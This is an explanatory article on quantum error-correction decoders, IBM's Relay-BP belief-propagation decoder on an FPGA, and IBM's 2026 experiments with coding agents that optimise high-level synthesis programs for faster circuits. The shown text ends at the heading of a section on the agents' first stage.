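# IBM's AI chip-design agents and the 52-fold cut in a quantum decoder's estimated latency

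## What a quantum decoder does and how fast it must be

A quantum decoder is the classical algorithm and hardware that infer which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. *AI Chip Design* (Ivezic, PostQuantum.com, October 2026) reports that AI agents at IBM redesigned the circuit for one decoder and cut its estimated latency, the predicted time it needs to give an answer, 52-fold for $26. The value of this gain depends on how quickly a decoder must answer, which varies about a thousandfold between types of quantum computer.

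### Qubits, checks and the syndrome

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in state 0, state 1 or a superposition, which is a weighted combination of the two. Quantum algorithms depend on superpositions, but small disturbances from the surroundings or from imperfect control signals corrupt these states. Engineers therefore protect the information in one qubit, called a logical qubit, by spreading it across many error-prone devices, called physical qubits.

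The smallest example is the three-bit repetition code, which stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. An ordinary computer can repair a flipped bit by reading all three and taking the majority, but in a quantum computer, reading the qubits destroys the superposition. *Quantum Error Correction for Quantum Memories* (Terhal, 2013), a standard review of the field, describes how the machine can instead measure whether two qubits agree without revealing the value of either. A helper qubit interacts with both in turn, and the machine then measures only the helper. Two such checks are enough to locate any single flip.

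| Flipped qubit | Check on qubits 1 and 2 | Check on qubits 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same |
| 1 | Different | Same |
| 2 | Different | Different |
| 3 | Same | Different |

The pattern of check results is called the syndrome. It is the same for 000 and 111, so it reveals nothing about the stored information. The decoder for this code reads the table from right to left, from syndrome to error.

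The decoder can still be wrong. If qubits 1 and 2 both flip, the syndrome is "same, different", just as if only qubit 3 had flipped. A single flip is more likely, so the decoder selects qubit 3 for correction, and qubits that started as 000 end up as 111. If each qubit flips independently with a probability of 1%, two or more flip about 0.03% of the time, so the logical qubit fails less than one-thirtieth as often as a physical one.

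Practical codes are larger for two reasons. Qubits can suffer phase errors as well as flips, and the repetition code cannot detect phase errors. The check measurements are also unreliable, so the machine repeats all of them continually. Each repetition is called a round, and the decoder looks for the most plausible set of errors across many rounds. The usual measure of a code's strength is its distance *d*, and a code of distance *d* can correct any error on up to (*d* − 1)/2 qubits, rounded down (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack*).

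The best-studied family is the surface code, which lays qubits out on a square grid and checks at most four neighbours at a time. At distance 7 it uses 49 data qubits to encode one logical qubit. A quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) code, in which each check involves few qubits and each qubit takes part in few checks, can need far fewer data qubits per logical qubit. One example, the Gross code, encodes 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits at distance 12. However, its checks connect qubits that lie far apart, and it is harder to decode.

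The Gross code has 144 checks, so a lookup table with a row for every possible result of a single round would need 2<sup>144</sup> rows, or about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>. That is far too many to be practical, so the decoder has to calculate its answer each time. IBM's decoders do this by belief propagation, which infers what went wrong by repeatedly passing estimates between the checks and the possible errors.

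### Latency and throughput

Throughput and latency both describe a decoder's speed. Throughput is the number of rounds the decoder can process per unit of time, and latency is the time it takes to give an answer after receiving its input.

*Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Jin, Yelin and Gu, 2026) describes Rapids, a decoder built on a single programmable chip for a distance-19 surface code. Rapids takes less than a microsecond per round, but its latency is about 20 microseconds. Its stages work on different rounds at the same time, so rounds finish less than a microsecond apart even though each one takes longer to pass through the circuit. Each stage also uses data from the next round. After the last real round arrives, the circuit must still process a buffer of blank rounds, which accounts for most of the latency.

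With a second chip, Rapids takes 0.49 microseconds per round and its latency falls to 13 microseconds. More chips would keep raising throughput, but Jin and colleagues estimate that the delay of passing data between chips would keep latency from falling below about 8 microseconds.

The decoder's own latency is also only part of the total delay. Tang, Alavisamani and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction*, a review by researchers from several hardware companies including IBM, add up the delay along the whole path: reading out the qubits, assembling the syndrome, sending it to the decoder, waiting for a free processor, decoding, and putting the result into a form that the control system can use. Studies time different parts of this path, so their figures are hard to compare. Many decoders also take longer on some syndromes than on others. Chen and colleagues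 give the example of a decoder that typically takes 200 nanoseconds but occasionally takes 50 microseconds, and argue that the slow cases matter more than the average.

### The backlog problem

For much of a computation, the machine does not need the decoder's answer immediately. During Clifford gates, a large class of operations, the control software can track the corrections due from gate to gate without applying them to the qubits, so the decoder can lag many rounds behind without harm.

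A universal quantum computer, however, needs at least one kind of operation besides Clifford gates, usually the T gate. To carry out a T gate on a logical qubit, the machine typically consumes a specially prepared helper state and makes a measurement. Whether it then applies a follow-up gate depends on the measurement result combined with the record of corrections, so the decoder must catch up before the machine can go on. Long algorithms contain many T gates. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA encryption key would take billions of Toffoli gates, each of which needs several T gates.

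Terhal first described what happens if the decoder is too slow. While the machine waits at a T gate, it must keep running its checks to preserve the stored information, so new syndrome data pile up. The ratio *f* is the rate at which the machine generates syndrome data divided by the rate at which the decoder processes them. If the first wait begins with *D* rounds undecoded, the machine produces *fD* new ones while the decoder clears them. The next dependent T gate has to wait for the decoder to clear those, which leaves *f*<sup>2</sup>*D*, and after *k* gates the backlog is *f*<sup>k</sup>*D*.

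Suppose that a round lasts 1 microsecond and that decoding it takes 1.2 microseconds, so that *f* is 1.2. The machine reaches a T gate with 100 rounds undecoded and waits 120 microseconds. In that time 120 more rounds arrive, which take 144 microseconds to decode at the next gate. Because the decoder is 20% too slow, the wait grows by a factor of 1.2 with each dependent gate. After 50 such gates in sequence it has grown by a factor of 1.2<sup>50</sup>, or about 9,100, to about a second. After 100 it is nearly three hours, and after 150 nearly three years.

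When *f* is below 1, the backlog shrinks. At 0.8, a backlog of 100 rounds falls to 80 at the next gate, then to 64, and soon vanishes. This is why a small shortfall in throughput is much worse than a long but steady latency, which adds the same delay at every dependent gate and only slows the computation. *NISQ+* (2020), a paper on a fast approximate decoder, derives the same *f*<sup>k</sup> growth and attributes it to the data generated while the machine is idle.

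The argument depends on the T gates. Terhal contrasts this case with a quantum memory, which only stores information and reads it out at the end. There, a slow decoder finishes late by the constant factor *f*, and the delay does not compound. A decoder can therefore be fast enough for a memory experiment but too slow for a computation.

Engineers can raise throughput in proportion to the hardware by cutting the stream of rounds into overlapping windows and decoding several at once. *How to choose a decoder for a fault-tolerant quantum computer?* (2023) describes an alternative circuit for the T gate, due to Daniel Litinski, that removes the gate's slowdown but requires more qubits. The same paper describes a feedback loop when the delay is large, in which longer waits mean more errors, more errors require a larger code, and a larger code takes longer to decode.

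Another way to decode fast enough is to use a cruder, faster algorithm, but it makes more mistakes, which only a larger code can make up for. Jin and colleagues compared Rapids with union-find, a fast method that earlier real-time decoders used. Union-find would need 1,921 physical qubits per logical qubit to match the error rate that Rapids reaches with 721.

### How long a round lasts

Superconducting machines, the kind that IBM and Google build, need the fastest decoders. Their rounds typically take about 1 microsecond, according to Chen and colleagues, so a decoder must handle about a million rounds per second. A round on Google's Willow processor takes 1.1 microseconds. In a live test, Willow's decoder had a latency of about 63 microseconds, according to Tang and colleagues. Latency can be longer than a round as long as the decoder's throughput keeps up. The target for latency is therefore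 looser, and estimates of the resources that large algorithms would need commonly assume that the machine can react within 10 microseconds.

Neutral-atom machines hold individual atoms in beams of light and move them around between operations. Moving and imaging the atoms takes up most of each round, which lasts from about 100 microseconds to several milliseconds. Trapped-ion machines, which hold charged atoms in electric fields, are similarly slow. Chen and colleagues set the required throughput for both types at about a thousand rounds per second.

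One recent decoder falls between these requirements. Kell, Herr and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code*, ran a belief-propagation decoder for a code with 174 logical qubits on a programmable chip. At a physical error rate of 1 in 10,000 it took 5.1 microseconds on average for one round, and never more than 97.9. Against the budget of 1 millisecond that they assume for atoms and ions, even the worst case is ten times faster than necessary, and one set of hardware could serve many groups of logical qubits in turn. On a superconducting machine with a 1-microsecond round the average alone would be five times too slow. The 5.1 microseconds would fit within a 10-microsecond reaction time, but unless several copies of the circuit shared the work, the backlog would grow about fivefold at every dependent gate. (The comparison is hypothetical in one respect, since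 this code needs long-range connections that superconducting chips cannot easily provide.)

Slower quantum computers can often do without special decoding circuits. IonQ, a maker of trapped-ion computers, announced in September 2026 that a decoder on one ordinary processor had kept up with simulated circuits of up to 408 logical qubits, adding as little as 0.02% to their running time. It was a laptop processor using twelve cores, according to Ivezic in *IonQ's Real-Time Decoder Runs on a Single Laptop CPU* (2026). Quantinuum has gone beyond simulation, using a graphics processor to decode during a logical computation on its trapped-ion machine Helios, as Ur Rehman reported in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (2026). An earlier evaluation for Helios, cited by Tang and colleagues, allowed 2 milliseconds for decoding and found a median decoding time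 of 67 microseconds.

### Clock cycles, FPGAs and custom chips

A digital chip works in step with a clock, a signal that switches on and off at a fixed rate. In each period of that signal, called a clock cycle, every part of the circuit can complete one small step. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture by changing how its small configurable logic units, multipliers and memory blocks connect. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a custom chip whose circuit is fixed at manufacture. It is generally faster and uses less power, but it can't be rewired if a better decoding method comes along. Jin and colleagues estimate that Rapids as an ASIC would take 0.30 microseconds per round with a latency of 6.5 microseconds, and would draw about 10 watts instead of the FPGA's 250.

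Large designs on current FPGAs run at no more than about 500 million cycles per second, which allows about 500 cycles in a 1-microsecond round. A general-purpose processor spends part of its time fetching instructions and moving data, and other programs may interrupt it. Graphics processors and similar accelerators perform many operations at once, but their design favours throughput over latency. The real-time version of AlphaQubit 2, a neural-network decoder that runs on such an accelerator, can take up to a millisecond to return a result. In a dedicated circuit, each step of the algorithm has its own hardware, many steps run in the same cycle, and the designer can count the cycles in advance.

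The decoder of Kell and colleagues processes one check per 5.7-nanosecond clock cycle. The code produces 576 checks, so one iteration of belief propagation takes about 3.3 microseconds. Easy syndromes need one or two iterations, and the designers cap the hardest at 30, which gives a worst-case latency of 97.9 microseconds.

Handling several checks in the same cycle would reduce the number of cycles in each iteration, but it would also take more memory and wiring. One copy of this decoder already fills over half of the memory blocks on a large FPGA, so a second does not fit. A fully parallel version would have to route hundreds of thousands of signals at once, and that much wiring would slow the clock, making each cycle longer.

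## 2025: IBM's Relay-BP decoder runs on a programmable chip

In October 2025, IBM engineers described an FPGA decoder for the Gross code, a qLDPC code central to the company's plans. The decoder runs Relay-BP, a variant of belief propagation that IBM researchers had introduced in June. In November, IBM announced in *Scaling for quantum advantage and beyond* (2025) that a decoding task now took "less than 480ns". That figure is an average for simulated errors at a low physical error rate, and some syndromes take longer.

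### The Gross code as a decoding problem

The Gross code encodes 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits and is named for the latter number, a gross being twelve dozen. A surface code of the same distance needs 144 data qubits for each logical qubit, or 1,728 for 12. The Gross code also has 144 checks, each involving six data qubits and using its own helper qubit, so it needs 288 physical qubits in total. Other qLDPC codes have a higher ratio of logical to data qubits. Kell and colleagues describe the Gross code's 8.3% as modest, and their own code reaches 34%, though only at distance 8.

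Half of the checks detect flips and the other half detect phase errors. A decoder can solve the two halves separately (split decoding) or together (joint decoding). Split decoding is easier, but it doesn't account for faults that cause both kinds of error at once.

IBM's researchers test their decoders on a simulated memory experiment, in which the qubits only store information through 12 noisy rounds followed by one perfect round. A check "fires" when its result changes from one round to the next, and the decoder works with these changes. With 72 checks of each kind and 13 rounds, each half of the problem has 936 possible firings. Faults can occur in any gate, preparation or measurement, or while a qubit is idle. After merging faults that make exactly the same checks fire, about 9,000 possible errors remain in each half. The joint problem has about 2,000 check results and 71,000 possible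 errors.

A matrix *H* records which errors affect which checks. It has a row for each check result and a column for each possible error, with a 1 wherever the error changes the check. If the vector *e* marks the errors that occurred, the syndrome is *s* = *He*, where 1 + 1 counts as 0 because two errors on the same check cancel out. The decoder is given *H* and *s* and searches for a likely set of errors that would produce *s*.

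This set only needs to have the same effect on the stored information as the set that occurred. An answer that matches the syndrome is a valid candidate, but *Scaling Pêlagos* (2026) points out that it may still leave the logical qubits incorrect.

### Belief propagation step by step

Belief propagation gives each possible error a score, the natural logarithm of the odds that the error did not occur. A positive score means that the error is probably absent and a negative score that it is probably present. An error with probability *p* starts with the score

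*λ* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*),

which is about 4.6 when *p* is 1%. The checks and the possible errors then exchange messages on the same scale. Müller, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Improved belief propagation is sufficient for real-time decoding of quantum memory*, the paper that introduced Relay-BP, use a version called min-sum. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Every check *i* sends a message to every possible error *j* that it involves:

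   *μ*<sub>i→j</sub> = *S*<sub>i</sub> × (product of the signs of *ν*<sub>k→i</sub>) × (smallest |*ν*<sub>k→i</sub>|)

Here *ν*<sub>k→i</sub> is the latest message from error *k* to the check, and *k* runs over all the check's possible errors except *j*. *S*<sub>i</sub> is −1 if the check has fired and +1 if it has not. In the first iteration, each *ν* is its error's starting score.

2. Every possible error replies to each of its checks with its starting score plus the messages from its other checks:

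   *ν*<sub>j→i</sub> = *λ*<sub>j</sub> + (sum of *μ*<sub>k→j</sub> over all checks *k* except *i*)

3. The error's new score includes the messages from all its checks:

   *M*<sub>j</sub> = *λ*<sub>j</sub> + (sum of *μ*<sub>k→j</sub> over all checks *k*)

4. The decoder proposes every error whose score is negative. If these errors reproduce the syndrome, it stops. Otherwise it starts another iteration, up to a fixed limit.

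The first formula follows from the rule that a check fires when an odd number of its errors have occurred. If a check has fired and all its other errors look absent, error *j* is probably present. This conclusion is only as reliable as the least certain of the other scores, so the formula takes the smallest magnitude. Comparisons and additions need little circuitry, which is one reason for using min-sum instead of the exact probability formulas.

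Suppose that in the three-bit repetition code, qubits 1 and 3 each flip with a probability of 1% and qubit 2 with a probability of 2%. The starting scores are 4.6, 3.9 and 4.6. The code's two checks, one on qubits 1 and 2 and the other on qubits 2 and 3, both fire.

| Qubit | Starting score | Message from check on 1 and 2 | Message from check on 2 and 3 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | −3.9 | – | 0.7 |
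| 2 | 3.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −5.3 |
| 3 | 4.6 | – | −3.9 | 0.7 |

Each check here involves only two qubits, so the message it sends to one qubit is the other qubit's score with the sign reversed. Only qubit 2 ends up with a negative score. A flip of qubit 2 would make both checks fire, so the decoder stops after one iteration.

### Why belief propagation gets stuck on quantum codes

The repetition code has no loops, so a message that leaves a check can never return to it by another route. In the Gross code, messages travel in loops, so a score can reinforce or contradict itself. Quantum codes add another difficulty, degeneracy, in which different sets of errors can have the same syndrome and the same effect on the stored information.

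To illustrate the problem, suppose four possible errors are arranged in a ring, with one check between each pair of neighbours. If the check between errors 2 and 3 and the check between errors 4 and 1 both fire, either errors 1 and 2 together or errors 3 and 4 together would explain the result. In a degenerate code, both explanations can be correct, and the decoder could use either.

Min-sum finds neither of them. If the four errors are equally likely, they start with the same score *λ*, and the symmetry keeps their scores equal. After the first iteration, each score is +*λ*, so the decoder proposes no errors. After the second and third iterations, each is −*λ*, so it proposes all four errors, which would trigger none of the checks. After the fourth, the scores and messages return to their starting values, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

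Designers of classical codes can avoid such close alternatives, but qLDPC codes always have them because the checks create them. Applying a check's operation to all six of its data qubits leaves the stored information unchanged, so errors on any three of those qubits have the same effect and syndrome as errors on the other three.

### Ordered statistics decoding

When belief propagation fails to settle, decoders usually switch to ordered statistics decoding (OSD). OSD treats the syndrome as a system of linear equations and uses belief propagation's final scores to decide which errors to consider first.

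OSD ranks the possible errors from most to least likely. It goes down the list and keeps each column of *H* that is not a combination of columns already kept, until the kept columns can produce any syndrome the code allows. For one half of the Gross code, this takes roughly 900 columns. Exactly one combination of them matches the observed syndrome, so OSD always finds a valid candidate. It does this by Gaussian elimination, which solves equations by eliminating one unknown at a time. A further stage, called a combination sweep, tries small changes to this answer to find a more probable one.

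The combined method, BP+OSD, became the standard for accuracy, but it is poorly suited to real-time circuits. Belief propagation repeats the same small calculation at every check and every possible error, so a chip can do all these calculations at once. OSD, however, has to sort thousands of scores, and its elimination steps depend on one another and on the sorted order. Maurya, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *FPGA-tailored algorithms for real-time decoding of quantum LDPC codes*, judge standard OSD impractical on FPGAs because selecting the columns and inverting the large matrix take up most of the running time. Kell and colleagues know of no study of the delay in passing data between the two stages on FPGAs.

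### How Relay-BP works

Relay-BP keeps the message-passing structure and changes what each possible error remembers. In plain belief propagation, the starting score *λ*<sub>j</sub> enters the second and third steps unchanged at every iteration. Relay-BP replaces it with a mixture of the starting score and the score from the previous iteration:

*Λ*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) = (1 − *γ*<sub>j</sub>) *λ*<sub>j</sub> + *γ*<sub>j</sub> *M*<sub>j</sub>(*t* − 1)

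The number *γ*<sub>j</sub> is the memory strength of error *j*. At 0 the formula reduces to plain belief propagation, and at 0.5 it gives the starting score and the latest score equal weight. Earlier decoders used the same memory strength for every error. This can damp oscillations, but it treats the errors in the ring alike, so their scores would stay equal.

Relay-BP instead gives different errors different memory strengths. In the ring, suppose errors 1 and 2 have no memory, while errors 3 and 4 have a memory strength of 0.5. The table gives the scores in multiples of *λ*.

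| Iteration | Plain BP, all four errors | With memory, errors 1 and 2 | With memory, errors 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | +1 | +2 | −1.5 |

In the third iteration, the remembered score of −1 cancels the starting score of errors 3 and 4, so their scores diverge from those of the other two. After the fourth iteration, only errors 3 and 4 have negative scores. Together they match the syndrome, so the decoder stops.

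Real problems contain many overlapping loops, and the strengths that resolve one may not resolve another. Relay-BP therefore draws the strengths at random and tries several sets in successive runs, called legs. For the Gross code, Müller and colleagues gave the first leg a uniform strength of 0.125 and up to 80 iterations. Each later leg had up to 60 iterations, with strengths drawn between −0.24 and 0.66.

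The range includes negative values, which push an error's score away from where it last stood. According to IBM's article on the research, *Relay-BP*, this helps the algorithm abandon a wrong answer and look for another. Tristan Müller, the lead author, found the effect through an oversight in the code. The decoder was most accurate on the Gross code with ranges that included negative values, but the researchers list the reason as an open question.

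Each new leg starts from the final scores of the one before. Müller and colleagues compared this with starting each leg afresh, using joint decoding at a physical error rate of 0.3%. The chained legs failed about 7 times per million trials and needed 331 iterations on average, compared with about 14 failures per million and 578 iterations for independent legs.

A leg ends when it finds a set of errors that matches the syndrome or reaches its iteration limit. The whole decoder stops after finding a chosen number of solutions or after a maximum number of legs. It then returns the solution with the lowest total of starting scores, which is the most probable of those found. The number of solutions appears in the name, so Relay-BP-1 accepts the first it finds and Relay-BP-5 picks the best of up to five. Finding more solutions improves accuracy but takes more time. Extra hardware cannot run the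 legs of one chain in parallel, because each leg needs the result of the one before.

### Accuracy and speed in simulation

Müller and colleagues compared the decoders on the 12-round memory experiment under circuit-level noise, in which every operation in the check circuits can fail independently with the same probability. At a failure probability of 0.3%, Relay-BP-5 with split decoding had a logical error rate about ten times lower than BP+OSD, even though BP+OSD could use 10,000 iterations of belief propagation and a combination sweep. With joint decoding, Relay-BP-5's error rate was about a hundred times lower than BP+OSD's. Much of this second gain comes from joint decoding itself, since BP+OSD used split decoding.

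Relay-BP-1 beat BP+OSD by a factor of three with fewer than 30 iterations on average. Plain belief propagation remained orders of magnitude less accurate. A uniform memory strength helped at first, but the improvement levelled off near 50 iterations. Relay-BP-9 averaged 300 iterations and had half the error rate of Relay-BP-1. A version that sought 100 solutions did hardly any better than Relay-BP-9.

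Whether these iteration counts were fast enough depended on the assumed time per iteration. Twelve rounds of 1 microsecond each give the decoder 12 microseconds. Another group had reported an FPGA circuit that took 16 nanoseconds per iteration on a slightly simpler problem, so Müller and colleagues assumed 20 nanoseconds, which allows about 600 iterations. *Decoding Correlated Errors in Quantum LDPC Codes* (2025) applies the same 12-microsecond limit to a competing message-passing decoder, which also meets it on average at physical error rates below 0.3%.

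To compare Relay-BP with stronger alternatives, Maurya and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM, then designed two decoders that were much faster than standard OSD. One is a version of OSD for FPGAs that discards unlikely errors before solving the equations. The other groups nearby firing checks into clusters and solves each cluster separately. Given equal numbers of clock cycles, however, Relay-BP soon reached error rates ten times lower on the Gross code, and a hundred times lower on a code with twice as many data qubits. The cycle counts come from architectural models, not finished circuits, but the researchers think modest differences in clock speed could not close the gaps.

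### The decoder on the chip

*Real-time decoding of the gross code memory with FPGAs* (2025) replaced the assumed iteration time with that of an actual circuit. The engineers gave every check and every possible error its own small processing unit and wired related units together. All the check units calculate their messages in one clock cycle, and all the error units respond in the next. The messages travel over the wires, so no unit has to wait for access to a shared memory.

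Each iteration takes two clock cycles of 12 nanoseconds, or 24 nanoseconds in total. The clock is slow, at about 83 million cycles per second, while large FPGA designs can reach 500 million. The design is fast because it does so much in each cycle. The decoder of Kell and colleagues, which processes one check at a time for a larger code, needs about 3.3 microseconds per iteration.

To fit thousands of units on the chip, the engineers used less precise numbers. Each message is an integer from −15 to 15, stored as four bits and a sign, whereas the reference software uses 64-bit floating-point numbers. To simplify multiplication by the memory strength, the circuit also drops fractions before adding the partial results, so 15 × 7/8 comes out as 11 instead of 13.1.

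Despite these approximations, the four-bit version, with suitable settings, matched the logical error rate of the floating-point software for split decoding. Joint decoding needed six bits, and the chip does not do it. The chip therefore does not run the version of Relay-BP with the hundredfold advantage over BP+OSD. In November 2026, Jin and colleagues still classed joint floating-point Relay-BP as an offline method and used the four-bit split version as their real-time comparison.

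The chip is the XCVU19P, AMD's second-largest FPGA. The decoder uses 2.1 million of the chip's logic units, or 52%, and draws 58 watts. About two-thirds of the logic units it uses make up the processing units for possible errors, and just under a quarter make up those for checks. The design handles only one half of the split problem, so decoding both halves at this size would require a second chip.

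Later work shows how much space the fully parallel layout takes up. *A Scalable FPGA Architecture for Real-Time Decoding of Quantum LDPC Codes* (2026) describes a joint decoder for the Gross code that uses about 122,000 logic units, one-seventeenth as many as IBM's. It relies far more on the chip's memory blocks, and three copies fit on one FPGA.

IBM's engineers tested their decoder with synthetic syndromes, which are simulated check results. A controller sent one round every microsecond over high-speed serial links and compared the decoder's proposed errors, number of iterations and final logical result with those of a software model. This tested whether the circuit implements the algorithm correctly and whether data move through the system as intended, but not whether the noise model resembles a real quantum processor.

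### What 480 nanoseconds measures

The 480-nanosecond figure is the circuit's 24 nanoseconds per iteration multiplied by the average number of iterations needed for a window of 12 rounds. That average is roughly 20 at a physical error rate of 0.1%, the lowest the engineers examined. Dividing 480 by 12 gives the paper's other headline figure, 40 nanoseconds per round.

The paper gives IBM's "less than 480ns" figure as an average, although the phrase could suggest an upper limit, and it reports no worst-case time. Müller and colleagues allowed Relay-BP-1 up to 301 legs, or 18,080 iterations in all. At 24 nanoseconds per iteration, a syndrome that used every leg would take about 434 microseconds, some 900 times the average. Such cases are rare, and an operator could set a lower limit, though decoding would then fail more often. Maurya and colleagues found that the slow cases did not cause a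 growing backlog in the memory experiments they simulated.

The figure also covers only the decoding core, not the time to collect 12 rounds, send the data over the serial links and return the result to the control system.

Two separate claims of a tenfold advantage accompanied the result. The first compares the decoder's speed with the pace of the quantum computer. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, told Reuters that the implementation was "10 times faster than what is needed" (*IBM says conventional AMD chips can run quantum computing error correction algorithm*, 2025). This claim is about average throughput, and the paper's figures support it at a physical error rate of 0.1%, where the decoder takes 40 nanoseconds per round. That is 25 times faster than a machine with 1-microsecond rounds.

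The margin is somewhat smaller in continuous operation because successive windows overlap. In the arrangement the engineers analysed, the decoder examines 12 rounds but makes final decisions about only the first 8, then moves forward by 8. It therefore has 8 microseconds per window, enough for 333 iterations. It needs 20 on average, so the margin is a factor of about 17. The margin shrinks as errors become more frequent, and the paper claims an average below 1 microsecond per round only for physical error rates under 0.3%.

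IBM's second claim, made in the November announcement, is that 480 nanoseconds is about an order of magnitude faster than the "startup cost" of other leading systems. The description fits NVQLink, Nvidia's architecture for connecting quantum computers to graphics processors. *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* (2025) reports a maximum round trip of 3.96 microseconds for NVQLink's network, about eight times IBM's figure. But Nvidia's figure covers only the data's trip to the processor and back, while IBM's is an average decoding time that excludes the trip, so their ratio does not show which complete system would return a result sooner.

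Tom's Hardware, in *IBM unveils new 'Quantum Nighthawk' 120-qubit processor and software stack*, reported this as a decoder "roughly ten times faster than previous iterations", but IBM's announcement did not compare the decoder with IBM's earlier ones.

The more limited result still matters. In TechNewsWorld's *IBM Makes Quantum Breakthrough With Off-the-Shelf Chips*, Diego Ruiz, a physicist at the competing company Alice & Bob, said the decoder removed a potential bottleneck for codes of this kind. These codes use fewer qubits, but until then there was a risk that no accurate decoder could keep up.

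The engineers named real syndrome data and logical operations as the next steps. Logical operations make decoding harder because they can involve several code blocks at once, which enlarges the matrix, and the decoder for one half of a single block already fills half of a very large FPGA. Some of them, such as T gates, also make the machine wait for the decoder, so a low average decoding time is no longer enough. IBM acknowledges in its article on Relay-BP that existing decoding hardware is not compact enough for the logical operations it wants to perform.

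## March 2026: IBM's coding agents rewrite programs for faster circuits

Seven months before the decoder result, four IBM researchers tested whether general-purpose coding agents could design faster circuits. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs tools on it and revises it based on the results. In *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis*, Bhandwaldar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents work on twelve test programs, none of them a quantum decoder. A design tool estimated that the resulting circuits were about seven times faster on average than the baseline. The agents had no special training in hardware, and most of the improvements they found were techniques hardware engineers already use.

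### From program to circuit

Engineers usually describe a digital circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog. An RTL description specifies what each part of the circuit does in each clock cycle. In high-level synthesis (HLS), engineers instead write an ordinary program, usually in C or C++, and a software tool translates it into RTL.

A program does not specify how many adders the circuit has or when each one is used, so the tool determines both. *C2HLSC* (2024) divides this work into scheduling, which assigns each operation to a time, and allocation and binding, which assign it to a piece of hardware. If a program adds four pairs of numbers, the circuit could use one adder for four cycles or four adders for one cycle. Both circuits give the right sums, but the one with four adders is faster and larger.

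Programmers guide the tool with pragmas, instructions in the program for building a particular part of the circuit. They often have to restructure the code as well. Bhandwaldar and colleagues cite a genomics program in which pragmas and other hardware-specific changes made up more than 40% of the lines.

The tool produces the RTL and a report on the expected circuit. A run may take only minutes, so an engineer or an agent can compare many designs without building any of them. In Vitis HLS, the AMD tool that IBM's agents used, the report lists the latency of each loop and module in clock cycles and nanoseconds, and the memory blocks, multipliers and logic units each would need. According to AMD's *Interpreting the HLS Report* (2025), the latencies are estimates and may differ from those of the final circuit.

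The report may also show a question mark instead of a number if a loop's iteration count can vary. Belief propagation runs in such a loop, so a single latency estimate for a decoder that uses it depends on an assumed number of iterations.

### Pipelining, unrolling and memory partitioning

Three standard changes make loops faster. The loop below adds two lists of 1,000 numbers and includes pragmas for two of the changes, pipelining and unrolling.

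```
for (int i = 0; i < 1000; i++) {
  #pragma HLS PIPELINE II=1
  #pragma HLS UNROLL factor=8
  c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

Suppose each step of the loop takes 10 cycles to read two numbers, add them and store the result. Without the pragmas, if each step has to finish before the next begins, the loop's 1,000 steps take 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 cycles.

Pipelining starts the next step before the last one has finished, as on an assembly line. The initiation interval is the number of cycles between one start and the next, and the depth is the number of cycles that one step takes from start to finish. As de Fine Licht, Besta and colleagues explain in *Transformations of High-Level Synthesis Codes for High-Performance Computing* (2018), the total is

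cycles = (iterations − 1) × initiation interval + depth.

With an interval of 1, the loop takes 999 × 1 + 10 = 1,009 cycles. The first sum takes 10 cycles, and the other 999 follow at one per cycle.

Unrolling builds several copies of the loop's circuit so several steps can run at once. With eight copies, the loop needs 125 iterations, each handling eight pairs of numbers. The formula then gives 124 × 1 + 10 = 134 cycles, but only if the memory can supply eight numbers from each list every cycle. According to AMD's *Memory Port Contention* (2026), the memory blocks on an FPGA usually have one or two ports, and each port allows one access per cycle. With two ports, eight accesses take four cycles, so the interval rises to 4 and the total to 124 × 4 + 10 = 506 cycles.

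Memory partitioning removes this bottleneck by spreading each list over several memory blocks. Four blocks with two ports each allow eight accesses per cycle, which brings the interval back to 1.

| Circuit | Initiation interval | Cycles | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 10 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Pipelined | 1 | 1,009 | 10 |
| Pipelined and unrolled eightfold | 4 | 506 | 20 |
| Pipelined, unrolled eightfold and partitioned | 1 | 134 | 75 |

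Unrolling can slow a circuit down. Bhandwaldar and colleagues describe a loop that reverses a string, where full unrolling raised the latency from 26 to 71 cycles because too many operations needed the memory ports at once. Unrolling also makes the circuit larger, since eight copies need about eight times as much logic, and the extra wiring may slow the clock. If the clock cycle in the example grew from 10 to 12 nanoseconds, the 75-fold cut in cycles would shorten the running time only 62-fold.

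Pipelining helps much less when each step needs the result of the previous one, as when a loop adds up a list of numbers and each addition takes several cycles. If an addition takes 5 cycles, 1,000 additions take about 5,000 cycles. One remedy de Fine Licht and colleagues describe is to reorder the work so that the circuit updates several running totals in turn. Each addition then has time to finish before the circuit returns to the same total.

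Belief propagation has both kinds of loop. Its iterations must run one after another because each needs the messages from the one before, but the checks within an iteration can work independently. Kell and colleagues' decoder resembles a pipelined loop over the checks with an initiation interval of 1, and IBM's Relay-BP chip resembles the same loop fully unrolled.

### How the baseline changes a speed-up

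The 75-fold speed-up in the example requires only standard changes to naive code, not a new algorithm. The starting point is also questionable, because Vitis HLS automatically pipelines loops with more than 64 iterations, according to AMD's *Pipelining Loops* (2026). By default, the tool would therefore already turn the naive code into the 1,009-cycle circuit, and the final circuit is only 7.5 times faster than that.

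Real programs can show much larger gains. Years before coding agents existed, De Fine Licht and colleagues improved naive HLS code for three common scientific calculations by hand. Matrix multiplication became 18,410 times faster. A stencil calculation, which updates each point of a grid from its neighbours, became 11,390 times faster. A simulation of many interacting bodies became 258 times faster. They note that naive HLS code typically performs worse than naive software, partly because FPGAs have slower clocks and no built-in cache. A 52-fold gain like the one in the October decoder report would therefore be unremarkable over naive code, but impressive over a design that experts had already optimised.

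### Stage 1: optimising each part of the program

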